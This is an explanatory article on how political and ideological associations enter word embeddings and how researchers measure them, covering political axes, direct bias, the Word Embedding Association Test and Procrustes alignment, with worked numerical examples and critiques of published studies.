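# Measuring political and ideological bias in word embeddings, and testing whether debiasing removes it

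## How political associations get into word vectors

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, a list of perhaps 50 to 1,000 numbers, learned from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. Search engines and text classifiers use embeddings because arithmetic on the vectors can approximate judgements about meaning, and social scientists use them to study how groups talk. American Democrats and Republicans often use different words around the same issue, so vectors learned from their speeches or newspapers reflect those differences. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to measure such associations, remove them, and test whether the removal worked.

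Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to linguists of the 1950s who noticed this pattern in synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor". The crudest method counts how often every other word occurs within four words of a given word, and uses those counts as its vector. In Wikipedia text, "digital" occurs near "computer" 1,670 times and near "pie" 5 times, while "cherry" occurs near "computer" twice and near "pie" 442 times.

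Cosine similarity compares two such rows. Multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Frequent words have longer vectors, so without dividing by length they would look similar to almost everything. Jurafsky and Martin use the counts for "pie", "data" and "computer" to get a cosine of 0.996 between "information" and "digital", and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

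### Word2vec and GloVe

Raw counts produce very long vectors of mostly zeros. Google's word2vec program instead learns short vectors by prediction. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two versions. Continuous bag-of-words predicts a word from the average of its neighbours, and skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) added negative sampling, which reduces the prediction to a yes-or-no question about one pair of words at a time.

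Every word starts with two random vectors, one for when it is the target and one for when it is somebody else's context. The program then moves through the text. Suppose it reaches "immigrants" and finds "criminals" two words away. It takes the dot product of the target vector of "immigrants" and the context vector of "criminals", and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). It also draws some noise words at random (two to five for a large corpus, five to twenty for a small one) and does the same for those. Training lowers the quantity

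−[ log σ(c · w) + Σ log σ(−n · w) ]

where w is the target, c the real neighbour and each n a noise word. In practice each step pulls w and c towards each other and pushes w away from the noise. The pull depends on how wrong the prediction was. At a dot product of 0 the predicted probability is 0.5, and each vector moves by half of the other one, times a small learning rate. At a dot product of 3 the probability is already 0.95 and the pull has shrunk to about a twentieth.

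When "criminals" appears beside "immigrants" in the training text, training moves the target vector of one word towards the *context* vector of the other. Researchers usually compare target vectors with each other, and those of two words become similar mainly when the words share neighbours, such as "arrested" and "deported". Two words can therefore have a high cosine similarity even if they seldom appear together.

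GloVe, from Stanford, does the counting first and fits the vectors afterwards. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, look for vectors w and c, plus a constant for each word, such that

w · c + b + b′ ≈ log X

where X is the number of times the two words occur together. Their argument starts from ratios. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as probable. "Water" and "fashion" come out close to 1, because they do nothing to tell ice from steam. Subtract the equation for "steam" from the equation for "ice" and, apart from a constant, what remains is the difference between the two word vectors, multiplied by the context vector of "solid", on one side and the logarithm of a ratio of counts on the other. The difference between two vectors therefore has a meaning of its own: it registers which words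 favour one of the pair as company. Put two rival names for a policy in place of "ice" and "steam", and the difference registers which words go with each name.

Word2vec and GloVe both produce *static* embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. A contextual embedding is a vector for a single occurrence of a word, and it changes with the surrounding words. Studies in this literature usually get contextual embeddings from BERT, a language model from Google. A document embedding is one vector for a whole text, either an average of its word vectors or the output of a model built to produce document vectors.

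Researchers choose between static and contextual vectors partly for convenience. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022), in *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, averaged BERT's vectors for each political concept within each of several hundred online forums, because fitting separate static vectors to every forum would have taken too much computation. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, used static vectors because they found contextual ones hard to interpret for individual words.

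People still train static embeddings, though the technology is old. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new GloVe vectors and pointed to uses where computing power is limited or where someone needs to interpret the result. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) presents a liberal and a conservative word2vec model, each trained on 69 million tokens of news, podcasts and other text, for use alongside a large language model.

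### From framing to geometry

Political associations get into word vectors through framing, which means stressing some aspects of an issue over others. *Modeling Framing in Immigration Discourse on Social Media* (2021) follows the political scientist Robert Entman in listing four functions of framing: defining a problem, naming a cause, passing a judgement and proposing a remedy. Its scheme for immigration includes frames that present immigrants as heroes (good workers, cultural diversity), victims (of discrimination, of humanitarian crises) or threats (to jobs, public order or taxpayers). According to Hofmann and colleagues, American liberals tend to use the victim frame, while conservatives often frame immigrants as criminals.

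Framing can affect word vectors even when nobody states an opinion, because it changes which words appear near each other. If "immigrants" often appears near "asylum" and "families" in one corpus and near "illegal" and "crime" in another, the co-occurrence counts will differ, and training on each corpus will give "immigrants" a vector close to those of different words.

Hofmann and colleagues distinguish two links that framing creates. The semantic link connects one word to another, such as "immigrants" to "criminals". The indexical link connects a way of talking to a group of people. Conservatives are the ones who tend to link "immigrants" to "criminals", so the position of a forum's vector for "immigrants" is evidence of the forum's politics. In the extreme case, one could predict the ideology of a text from the vector alone. The distinction is useful because a debiasing method can weaken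 one link and leave the other. It might move "immigrants" away from "criminals" but leave a subtler trace that lets a classifier tell left from right.

Real examples largely match the theory. *When Words Divide* (Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich, 2026) found that on Reddit, the nearest neighbours of "radicals" included "marxists", "leftists" and "communists" in right-leaning communities, and "reactionaries", "antifascists" and "neoliberals" in left-leaning ones. *Frankly Speaking* (Robinette, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) studied newsletters from members of Congress and found that by 2024 Democrats used "integrity" alongside language about access and election administration, while Republicans used it alongside "citizenship verification" and "noncitizen voting". It would be a mistake to generalise from such clear examples, though, because most of the election vocabulary in *Frankly Speaking*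 differed between the parties no more than other words of similar frequency did.

The window, the number of words on each side that count as context, also affects how much of this a table picks up and of what kind. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment on "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter novels. With a window of two words, its nearest neighbours were other fictional schools; with five, they were characters and things from the novels. Narrow windows tend to find words that could replace the target, while wide ones tend to find words related to its topic. Yitzchak and colleagues used a window of two and Robinette and colleagues used five, so their lists of nearest neighbours are not quite the same kind of evidence.

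Some of a frame's meaning is also lost when it becomes a vector, because co-occurrence doesn't show who is being quoted or whether the writer approves. *When People are Floods* (2025) examined dehumanising metaphors for immigrants on social media. Conservative ideology was associated with more use of these metaphors overall, but liberals also used them often, and creature metaphors were more common among more extreme liberals. Many of those tweets were sympathetic ("they hunt them like animals, they cage them like animals"), and others paraphrased conservative politicians who had spoken of "rats" and an "infestation". In word2vec training, all of these tweets count simply as "immigrants" appearing near animal words.

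Some of the difference between conservatives and liberals does show up in their finer word choices. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (2026) found that conservative tweets used more specific and more negative parts of the animal metaphor for immigrants, while liberal tweets portrayed immigrants as prey, caged or hunted. Still, an association in a word vector is evidence of which words appear together, and inferring the speaker's attitude from it requires a further argument.

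### One tax, two names

"Estate tax" and "death tax" have the same denotation, meaning that they refer to the same thing, an American tax on inherited wealth. They differ in connotation, the attitude or allegiance that using a phrase conveys. Republicans prefer "death tax", so a listener can infer something about a speaker who uses it. Webson and colleagues take the distinction between denotation and connotation from a philosophical tradition going back to Gottlob Frege, who separated what a term refers to from how it presents that thing.

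Word2vec cannot make this separation because it learns only from which words appear near each other. It has no vector for "death tax" unless someone joins the two words first, and the vector for "death" alone also reflects unrelated contexts such as funerals. Mikolov and colleagues joined pairs of words that occur together much more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, and treated each pair as one word. Webson and colleagues did the same with political expressions. Sometimes it is better to split a phrase. Robinette and colleagues split "voter fraud" back into two words because they wanted to track "voter" and "fraud" separately and needed enough occurrences of each.

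Before trying to separate denotation from connotation, Webson and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.89 between the vectors for "estate tax" and "death tax" in about 382,000 sentences of congressional debate. The cosine was 0.96 in a larger set of 5.7 million sentences and 0.93 in partisan news. The absolute cosine is a poor guide to the size of the party difference, because "political speech" and "campaign spending" reach 0.99 in the news vectors, and few people would call those synonyms.

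Near "government-run healthcare" and "economic stimulus", words from the news corpus grouped about as strongly by party as by policy, even though a single set of word vectors was built from left and right sources together, without party labels. Each side's vocabulary presumably clusters because writers on that side use the same surrounding words.

Denotation and connotation are not always as easy to separate as they are for a tax. When right-leaning Reddit users write "radicals" near "marxists" and left-leaning users write it near "reactionaries", they are plausibly referring to different people. A method that treated every party difference as connotation would miss this difference in denotation.

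### Directions and projection in two dimensions

A made-up example with two axes shows what removing a political association means geometrically. The horizontal axis stands for tax policy and the vertical axis for party, with Democratic usage below zero and Republican usage above. "Estate tax" is at (4, −1) and "death tax" is at (4, 1). Their cosine is (16 − 1)/17, or about 0.88, which happens to be close to the figure from the smaller set of debates.

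The arrow from "estate tax" to "death tax" points straight up, which gives a *direction* in the space. Each word has a component along this direction, which is +1 for "death tax" and −1 for "estate tax". Debiasing papers use *projection* to mean subtracting this component, though elsewhere the word can mean the component itself. The subtraction removes the connotation but keeps the reference to the tax, so both phrases land on (4, 0) and their cosine rises to 1.

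If we add "Republican" at (1, 4) and "Democrat" at (1, −4), their cosine is about −0.88. The same subtraction moves both to (1, 0), which makes their vectors identical. For these words, party *is* the denotation, so the subtraction that fixed the tax example erases the difference in their meaning. Much of the difficulty in debiasing is deciding which words to apply the subtraction to.

A *subspace* is everything reachable by combining one or more directions. Here the vertical line is a one-dimensional subspace, and removing it leaves only the horizontal line. Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabeled dimensions. A political direction usually runs diagonally across all of them, and the researcher has to estimate it from examples. One direction may not be enough. In their work on political forums, Hofmann and colleagues needed between 6 and 19 dimensions out of BERT's 768.

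### Three things called bias

Whether to subtract a political association from word vectors depends on what "bias" means, and researchers use the term carelessly. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on slanted news and found that similar concepts had been given different names. Nobody had defined how far "linguistic bias" and "bias by word choice" overlap, for example. With word vectors, it helps to separate three senses of "bias".

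In one sense, bias is an accurate record of how a group talks. Hofmann and colleagues call their notion of ideological bias "inherently neutral" and use it to study political reasoning. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026) take the same view of gender in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*. They measured gender bias in vectors from 2018 Twitter data covering 99 countries and 51 regions of the United States, and compared it with statistics on gender gaps in education, politics, economics and health. Researchers doing this kind of work have no reason to remove the bias, because it is the data they are studying.

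Bias can also mean a slant in a general-purpose table of vectors that later systems inherit. One of Carlson and colleagues' two sets of vectors comes from 220 billion tokens of web pages, books and social media, nearly a third of it from Reddit. Nobody designed it to record political opinion, and people who download it may never consider what Reddit users argue about. Webson and colleagues showed how a search system can inherit such a slant. They built one on ordinary vectors from partisan news, and for right-leaning queries 57% of the top hundred documents came from right-leaning outlets. When they changed only the vectors, using ones meant to represent denotation alone, the results were almost evenly balanced, so the original vectors caused at least part of the tilt. Someone building a search engine for the general public would probably want to remove this tilt, but some searchers might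 not, because a person who types a partisan phrase may be looking for partisan articles.

In the remaining sense, bias is a nuisance that distorts a comparison meant to measure something else about the texts. Robinette and colleagues gathered part of their corpus by comparing document embeddings of newsletters with a set of query texts, and found 925 relevant newsletters that contained none of their keywords. If the wording of such queries were slightly closer to one party's language, that party's newsletters would score higher at equal relevance, and the sample would overrepresent that party before the analysis began. An analyst would therefore want to remove the party component from the document vectors used for selection but keep it in the word vectors used to measure differences between the parties.

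## Measuring slant within one embedding: political axes and association tests

The simplest measurements of political slant need only one table of word vectors. A researcher picks words with obvious political leanings, finds the direction that separates one side from the other, and looks at where other words fall along it. Most of the methods come from research on gender, where the starting words are much easier to find.

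### Building a political axis

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose seed words for the two poles, for example "conservative" and "conservatives" on one side and "liberal" and "liberals" on the other.
2. Combine their vectors into a single direction, the political axis.
3. Compute the component along the axis of every word under study. If all vectors have length 1, this is just the cosine between the word and the axis.
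4. Summarise the components in one number, such as an average or a correlation.

The easy way to do the second step is to subtract one average from another. Rozado (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias and the Biases of the Bias Catchers*, added up the vectors of the conservative seed words and scaled the sum to length 1, did the same for the liberal seed words, and subtracted the conservative vector from the liberal one. A word's component along the resulting axis is zero if the word is equally close to both poles and positive if it is closer to the liberal pole.

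In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". They subtracted the midpoint of each pair from both of its word vectors, which removes what the two words have in common. They then applied principal component analysis to the remainders and used the first principal component, the direction along which the remainders vary most, as the axis.

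One word pair isn't enough to define a gender direction, because the differences between paired words, such as "grandmother" minus "grandfather" and "gal" minus "guy", aren't parallel. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, people can "grandfather" a regulation, each pair has its own associations, and word counts in any finite corpus contain some noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore checked whether their ten pairs shared one main direction. The first principal component explained far more of the variation than any other, whereas with ten random vectors the share explained by each component fell gradually.

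The same check is worth running on political pairs, because principal component analysis returns the largest shared variation. If the words in each pair differ more in formality than in politics, the first component will be an axis of formality. The method also doesn't use the information about which word is labelled Republican, so swapping the two words in a pair leaves the result unchanged. The same swap would pull the axis the wrong way if it were computed as a difference of averages.

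### Direct bias

Once they have an axis g, Bolukbasi and colleagues summarise a whole embedding by its direct bias:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The sum runs over N, a set of words that ought to be neutral, and |N| is its size. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1 the score is the average absolute cosine. At c = 0 every word with any component along the bias direction counts as 1, which might suit software for college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. For 327 occupations in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, direct bias at c = 1 was 0.08.

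A score of 0.08 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.046 for the 300 dimensions of the Google News vectors. By that standard, the occupations lean a little less than twice as much as they would by chance, though this is only a rough guide because real word vectors aren't spread out at random. In 100 dimensions the chance figure is 0.08, so researchers can't directly compare scores from embeddings with different numbers of dimensions.

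The absolute value also discards the sign, so an embedding in which half the neutral words lean left and half lean right can have the same direct bias as one in which they all lean left. Researchers must choose which words ought to be neutral. Occupations are an obvious choice for gender, but for politics, people disagree about whether words such as "police", "tax" and "union" should have the partisan associations they do.

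### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, compares groups of words with each other and needs no separate axis. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people sort words into paired categories. People are quicker when a pairing seems natural to them, such as flowers with pleasant words. WEAT measures cosine similarity instead of speed.

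The test uses two sets of target words, X and Y, which must be the same size, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In a political version X might contain conservative words, Y liberal words, A pleasant words and B unpleasant words. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic is the sum of these scores over X minus the sum over Y. The effect size is

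d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The researcher gets the p-value from a permutation test. They pool the target words, split them into two equal sets in every possible way, and calculate the share of splits that give a statistic at least as large as the one from the original sets.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects with an effect size of 1.50, and European American names as more pleasant than African American names with 1.41. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, and the human tests had produced 1.35 and 1.17 for the same comparisons. However, the two sets of numbers are not on the same scale, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words and the test cannot measure how much the people who wrote the text differ from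 one another.

A small made-up example shows how the effect size and the p-value can come apart. Suppose two conservative words have association scores of 0.02 and 0.04, and two liberal words have scores of 0.10 and 0.12. All four are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but the liberal words more so. The means are 0.03 and 0.11, which differ by −0.08. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is √(0.0068/3), or 0.0476, so

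d = −0.08 / 0.0476 ≈ −1.68

This effect size is huge by psychologists' convention, but WEAT effect sizes cannot exceed 2 with the population standard deviation, or 1.73 for four words with the sample standard deviation. Any four words whose scores form two tight clusters matching the two sets will come close to the limit.

There are only six ways to split four words into a first pair and a second pair. With the liberal words first, so that the expected difference is positive, the real split gives 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. The other five give 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04 and −0.16. Only the real split reaches 0.16, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the lowest possible with six splits, whatever the scores. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns more generally that a large effect size in a permutation test does not guarantee high significance.

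With three words on each side there are 20 splits, so p can be no lower than 0.05. With four there are 70, and with eight there are 12,870. The formula in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017), like the one in the 2016 draft, counts only splits with a strictly greater statistic. This matters for tests this small because, taken literally, the formula would make p equal to 0 in the example. The wording in the surrounding text, "observed (or greater)", is more sensible because it also counts splits that equal the observed statistic.

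Adding words helps only if they add information. "Conservative" and "conservatives" probably have very similar vectors, and so do "liberal" and "liberals", so the researcher learns almost nothing new by including both forms. Doing so still multiplies the number of splits and can shrink the p-value.

The effect size also does not reflect the absolute size of a difference. Dividing all four scores in the example by ten leaves d at −1.68, though the averages then differ by less than 0.01. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) recommends caution with WEAT results because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias.

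WEAT and the political axis are closer relatives than they look. If all vectors have length 1, s(w) equals the dot product of w with the average of A minus the average of B. In other words, it is the component of w along an axis of pleasantness, apart from a scaling factor. The difference between the means of X and Y is then

(average of X − average of Y) · (average of A − average of B)

and this stays the same if the targets and attributes trade places. So one can put political words on a pleasantness axis or pleasant and unpleasant words on a political axis, and the raw difference will be the same. What changes is which words supply the standard deviation and the p-value.

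Researchers can also bring politics in through their choice of corpus. In *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) studied social bias in news articles from across the political spectrum. Their test words concern social groups, and the political comparison is between sources. They also warned that embeddings have several representation problems that matter for measures such as WEAT.

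### A political axis from politicians' tweets

Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews (2020), in *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings*, applied the method of pairs, previously used for gender, to American party politics. They collected tweets, excluding retweets, from 576 accounts of presidential candidates and members of Congress (258 Republican and 318 Democratic). They trained 100-dimensional embeddings on tweets from different groups of politicians and computed a direct bias score for each group. They did not try to debias the vectors.

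To find seed words, they drew word clouds of each party's most frequent words, looked for counterparts, and used their knowledge of American politics to add similar pairs, which gave 28 pairs in total. They dropped six that contained phrases and two more that contained a word missing from the data, such as "impotus", which left 20. Dropping the phrases was a loss because they included "gun rights" and "gun control", "pro life" and "pro choice", and "tax reform" and "tax scam", which are some of the clearest examples of rival vocabularies.

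Gordon and colleagues are open about the fact that their pairs are not opposites in the way that "she" and "he" are. They wanted words that the two sides might use for the same concept or for parallel ones. The surviving pairs are a mixed bag:

- "Redistricting" and "gerrymandering" can be two names for one activity, much like "estate tax" and "death tax".
- "Illegal" and "refugee" describe people in different legal situations.
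- "Mcconnell" and "pelosi" are two politicians.
- "Red" and "blue", and "right" and "left", have plenty of uses outside politics.

Some of these pairs differ in who is likely to say the words, and others in what the words refer to. "Trumpcare" is in the Republican column and "obamacare" in the Democratic one, although Democrats were the ones who liked to say "Trumpcare". Principal component analysis would ignore the order within a pair, but this example shows how easily a list can mix the party that uses a word with the party it refers to. An axis built from all 20 pairs blends denotation with connotation, and Gordon and colleagues do not report how much of the variation its first component explained.

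Counting how often each party uses a term could replace some of this judgement. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado compared text from language models with two sets of 1,000 two-word terms, each set containing terms that members of one party used often in their congressional remarks and members of the other used comparatively little. The method needs no word vectors, but lists like these could also supply seeds for an axis if the embedding treated each phrase as one word.

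Republican presidential candidates scored 0.97, by far the highest of any group. Candidates in both parties scored above other politicians of their party, and Republicans scored slightly higher than Democrats overall. Gordon and colleagues had expected candidates to be more extreme, because extreme views can build political momentum, and they attributed the 0.97 to Donald Trump's tweets.

The 0.97 figure is hard to take at face value. It comes from 4 accounts and 3,821 tweets, while the House Republicans had 363,772 tweets. If it is an average absolute cosine, a typical neutral word lies within about 14 degrees of the political axis or its opposite. Any two such words have an absolute cosine of at least 0.88 with each other, so "football" and "economy" might look almost like synonyms. That would be a very poor embedding for any purpose, and too little training text seems a likelier explanation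 than extraordinary partisanship.

These scores could have other explanations. Gordon and colleagues don't report which neutral words they used or the value of the exponent c, and an exponent near zero pushes almost any score towards 1. The presidential candidates in both parties also had the fewest tweets, so differences in corpus size might account for their higher scores.

Comparing the groups is also difficult because each embedding has its own axis. The scores still have meaning, since cosines within an embedding don't depend on how its dimensions are oriented, but the same 20 pairs may define a different contrast in each group's tweets. Among Republicans, the difference between "republicans" and "democrats" reflects how Republicans write about themselves and about their opponents. Direct bias in that embedding measures how closely other words line up with this contrast, not how Republican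 the group sounds. One way to avoid this would be to train a single embedding on all the tweets, build one axis, and weight each word by how often each group uses it.

Gordon and colleagues took some confidence from comparing the words nearest to "immigrant" in each embedding. These included "aliens", "arrested" and "murder" in the Republican embedding, and "refugees", "undocumented" and "indefinitely" in the Democratic one. This comparison doesn't use the axis, so it is weak evidence that the 20 pairs measure the right thing.

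They also accepted that a single line from left to right is a simplification, and suggested adding a second axis from authoritarian to libertarian. *PRISM* (2025) goes much further for news articles. It extracts controversial topics from a large news corpus, such as "Medicaid Overhaul and Health Care Funding", and finds indicators of bias for each. A model then reads an article together with each indicator and scores their agreement from 0 to 1. These scores form a document embedding with named dimensions, which can show that an article leans left on health care and right on guns. However, the scores measure the positions of articles, so they provide little information about the associations in a table of word vectors.

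### Sentiment words near the conservative pole

*Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) used pretrained embeddings that developers can download and put into their own systems. The study first appeared in 2019, and the journal version followed in 2020. A literature search in April 2019 found 28 papers on bias in word embeddings, of which 26 dealt with gender and none with political orientation.

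Rozado tested seven models built with word2vec, GloVe and FastText, and trained on text that included Google News, Wikipedia, Twitter and large crawls of the web. FastText is a related method that builds word vectors from fragments of words. For each model, he built axes for politics, gender, ethnicity, age, wealth and other characteristics. He then took 3,623 words that the Harvard General Inquirer, a dictionary for analysing texts, labels as positive or negative, and correlated the labels with the words' positions on each axis. He repeated this with 16 other sentiment lexicons.

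As a check, he built axes with clearly good and bad ends, such as death to life and dictatorship to democracy. Positive words fell towards life and democracy. On the political axes, negative words tended to lie nearer the conservative pole in all seven models.

The 2019 version reports the political effects as Pearson correlations. In the table below, a positive number means that positive words are closer to the liberal or Democratic pole. The first column of numbers averages the results over all 17 lexicons and seven models, giving larger lexicons more weight. The second gives the lowest and highest results among the seven models when Rozado used only the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from WEAT.

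| Political axis | Average, 17 lexicons | Range across models, 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ideology ("conservatives", "liberals") | 0.29 | 0.26 to 0.47 |
| Party names | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.61 |
| Presidential candidates since 2000 | 0.20 | −0.17 to 0.38 |
| Abstract ideologies ("conservatism", "liberalism") | 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| Extreme ideologies ("fascism", "communism") | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.33 |
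| Influential conservatives and liberals | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.45 |

These associations are mild. A correlation of 0.29 means that the sentiment labels account for about 8% of the variation in position on the axis, and for party names the figure is under 2%. On the same scale, the axis from poverty to wealth scored 0.46 and the one from ugly to beautiful 0.64. The association of negative words with Muslims, compared with Christians, was 0.26, and that of positive words with women, compared with men, was 0.14.

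The 50-word results also support Rozado's argument for larger lexicons. With so few words, three of the six political axes changed sign from one model to another. On the party axis, the GloVe vectors from Twitter leaned slightly towards Republicans, while one FastText model leaned heavily towards Democrats.

Rozado placed thousands of sentiment words on an axis built from a handful of political words, and the p-values for the 17 lexicons are below 10^−100. The tests treat the sentiment words as subjects, so the p-values are good evidence that other sentiment words would give a similar result, but no evidence that other political words would.

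In a separate test of the political words, Rozado deleted a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the words at the poles, rebuilt the axes, and repeated each experiment 500 times. Removing 25% barely changed the average results. Larger deletions often weakened the associations but rarely reversed them. He had expected this, since adding "pretty" to "beautiful" and "handsome" hardly moves their sum.

The deletion tests are reassuring about single words, but they only use subsets of the lists Rozado chose. Some of those choices are questionable. The pole for conservatism as an abstract ideology includes "illiberalism", and the opposite pole includes "egalitarianism", so one could expect the liberal side to look better before measuring anything. The lists of influential people include bare surnames such as "Gates", "Frank" and "Holder", whose vectors must also reflect other people and ordinary English words.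 Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had a similar problem with first names such as "Will", and dropped the 20% of names whose vectors were least like those of other names.

Agreement between the seven models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it may come from shared training text. Rozado took the average correlation of 0.77 between their results as a sign that different models had independently picked up the same associations. But three of the models were trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and two others were trained partly on Wikipedia.

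Rozado tested whether the political axis corresponds to anything outside the text by comparing it with campaign donations. In the Google News vectors, a profession's position on the axis correlated only mildly with the ratio of Democratic to Republican donations from its members. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used a similar measure to predict the percentage of women in 50 occupations and found a correlation of 0.90. The political axis seems to reflect real allegiances, but much more loosely than a gender axis reflects the share of women in each occupation.

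### Whether the association is a bias

In 2019 Rozado described the result as a systematic bias against conservatives, and suggested that researchers had overlooked it partly because universities lean left. The 2020 version keeps the finding, but in it Rozado explains that he calls such associations "bias" to stay consistent with earlier studies of gender and ethnicity. He doubts the term should cover all of them, because their causes are often unclear and probably varied, and he would like researchers to develop more precise terms.

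If negative words near African American names count as bias, the same pattern near conservative names seems to count too, unless researchers can explain what makes the cases different. Explaining the difference would require evidence about causes, which these correlations don't provide.

Several causes could put negative words near the conservative pole. The writers may dislike conservatives. The events they cover may also be responsible, since a president who takes a country to war will appear near "kill" and "death" whatever reporters think of the decision. Everyday meanings could contribute too, because "progressive" and "liberal" have flattering uses outside politics. That would fit the lower correlation for party names than for ideology words. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the axis of presidential candidates contains no ideology words and still has a correlation of 0.20.

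The cause may matter less to someone who builds software on these vectors. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a simple sentiment analyser that adds up how positive each word's associations are, so it would score a film review higher if the actors had European American names. Such a program might likewise rate a sentence about conservatives slightly lower than an otherwise identical sentence about liberals. Rozado raises a similar concern about systems that profile people or monitor speech on social media.

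Direct replies to the political finding are hard to find. The closest is a review for social psychologists. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) concludes that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias, including subtle biases that people may not express openly. This supports measurements like Rozado's, but it doesn't answer his doubt about the name, because a method can measure an association reliably without showing whether it comes from prejudice, events in the news or a second meaning of a word.

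## Measuring how far a word moves between ideology labels

A political axis locates a word in a single table of vectors, so it can't show whether Democrats and Republicans use the word differently. Measuring this difference requires a separate vector for the word under each ideology label, meaning the party, outlet leaning or community of the text it comes from. "Immigration", for example, has a Democratic vector and a Republican vector. These are called its label-specific vectors, and the distance between them is its cross-label distance.

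The distance is easy to compute once both vectors are in the same space. Most of the work goes into getting them there.

### Why separately trained vectors don't match

Suppose someone trains word2vec on Democratic speeches, trains it again on Republican speeches, and takes the cosine between the two vectors for "road". The result will probably be close to zero, even if both parties talk about roads in the same way. Training twice on the same speeches from different random starting vectors would cause the same problem.

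Word2vec learns only from dot products between word vectors and context vectors. If Q is a rotation, then

(Qw) · (Qc) = w · c

so turning the whole table changes nothing that training tries to get right. The random starting values decide which of the endless rotated versions comes out. The two tables are like two maps of a city printed at different angles: the distances between landmarks agree, but the coordinates don't.

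Rotation isn't the only change that preserves the dot products between word and context vectors. If we double every word vector along one dimension and halve every context vector along it, the dot products stay the same, but the angles between word vectors change, and no rotation can restore them. Tian, Zhang and Zou (2018), in *CoVeR*, add that training on different bodies of text may produce embeddings that aren't rotations of each other, in which case no proper alignment exists.

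### Orthogonal Procrustes alignment

The usual remedy is to train the tables separately and then look for the rotation that brings them closest together. The method takes its name from Procrustes, who in Greek myth stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. The orthogonal version is kinder, since it allows turning and mirror images but no stretching. It has five steps:

1. List the words that both vocabularies contain. Put their Democratic vectors in the rows of a matrix D and their Republican vectors, in the same order, in the rows of a matrix R. Researchers often scale every row to length 1 first.
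2. Compute M = DᵀR, a square matrix with one row and one column per dimension.
3. Take the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
4. Set Q = UVᵀ.
5. Multiply every Democratic vector by Q and compare it with the Republican vector of the same word.

This Q minimizes the sum of squared distances ‖DQ − R‖². Expanding the square gives ‖DQ‖² + ‖R‖² − 2 tr(QᵀM), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Q doesn't change lengths, so only the last term depends on Q. That term equals −2 Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ, where the σᵢ are the diagonal entries of the matrix Σ and the zᵢᵢ are those of the orthogonal matrix VᵀQᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1, so the squared distance is smallest when every zᵢᵢ equals 1, which is the case when Q = UVᵀ.

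The procedure assumes that most words keep their meaning, because it cannot distinguish a stable word from one that has moved. In a two-dimensional example with ten words, suppose nine mean the same to both parties and the tenth has turned by 60 degrees. The best rotation is about 5 degrees off, so the nine stable words seem to have moved slightly and the tenth by 55 degrees, which is a tolerable error. If five of the ten have turned by 60 degrees, the best rotation is 30 degrees off. All ten words seem to have moved by 30 degrees, and the measurement is useless. A researcher who expects widespread disagreement can fit Q on words that are probably neutral and apply it to the rest, but must choose those neutral words in advance.

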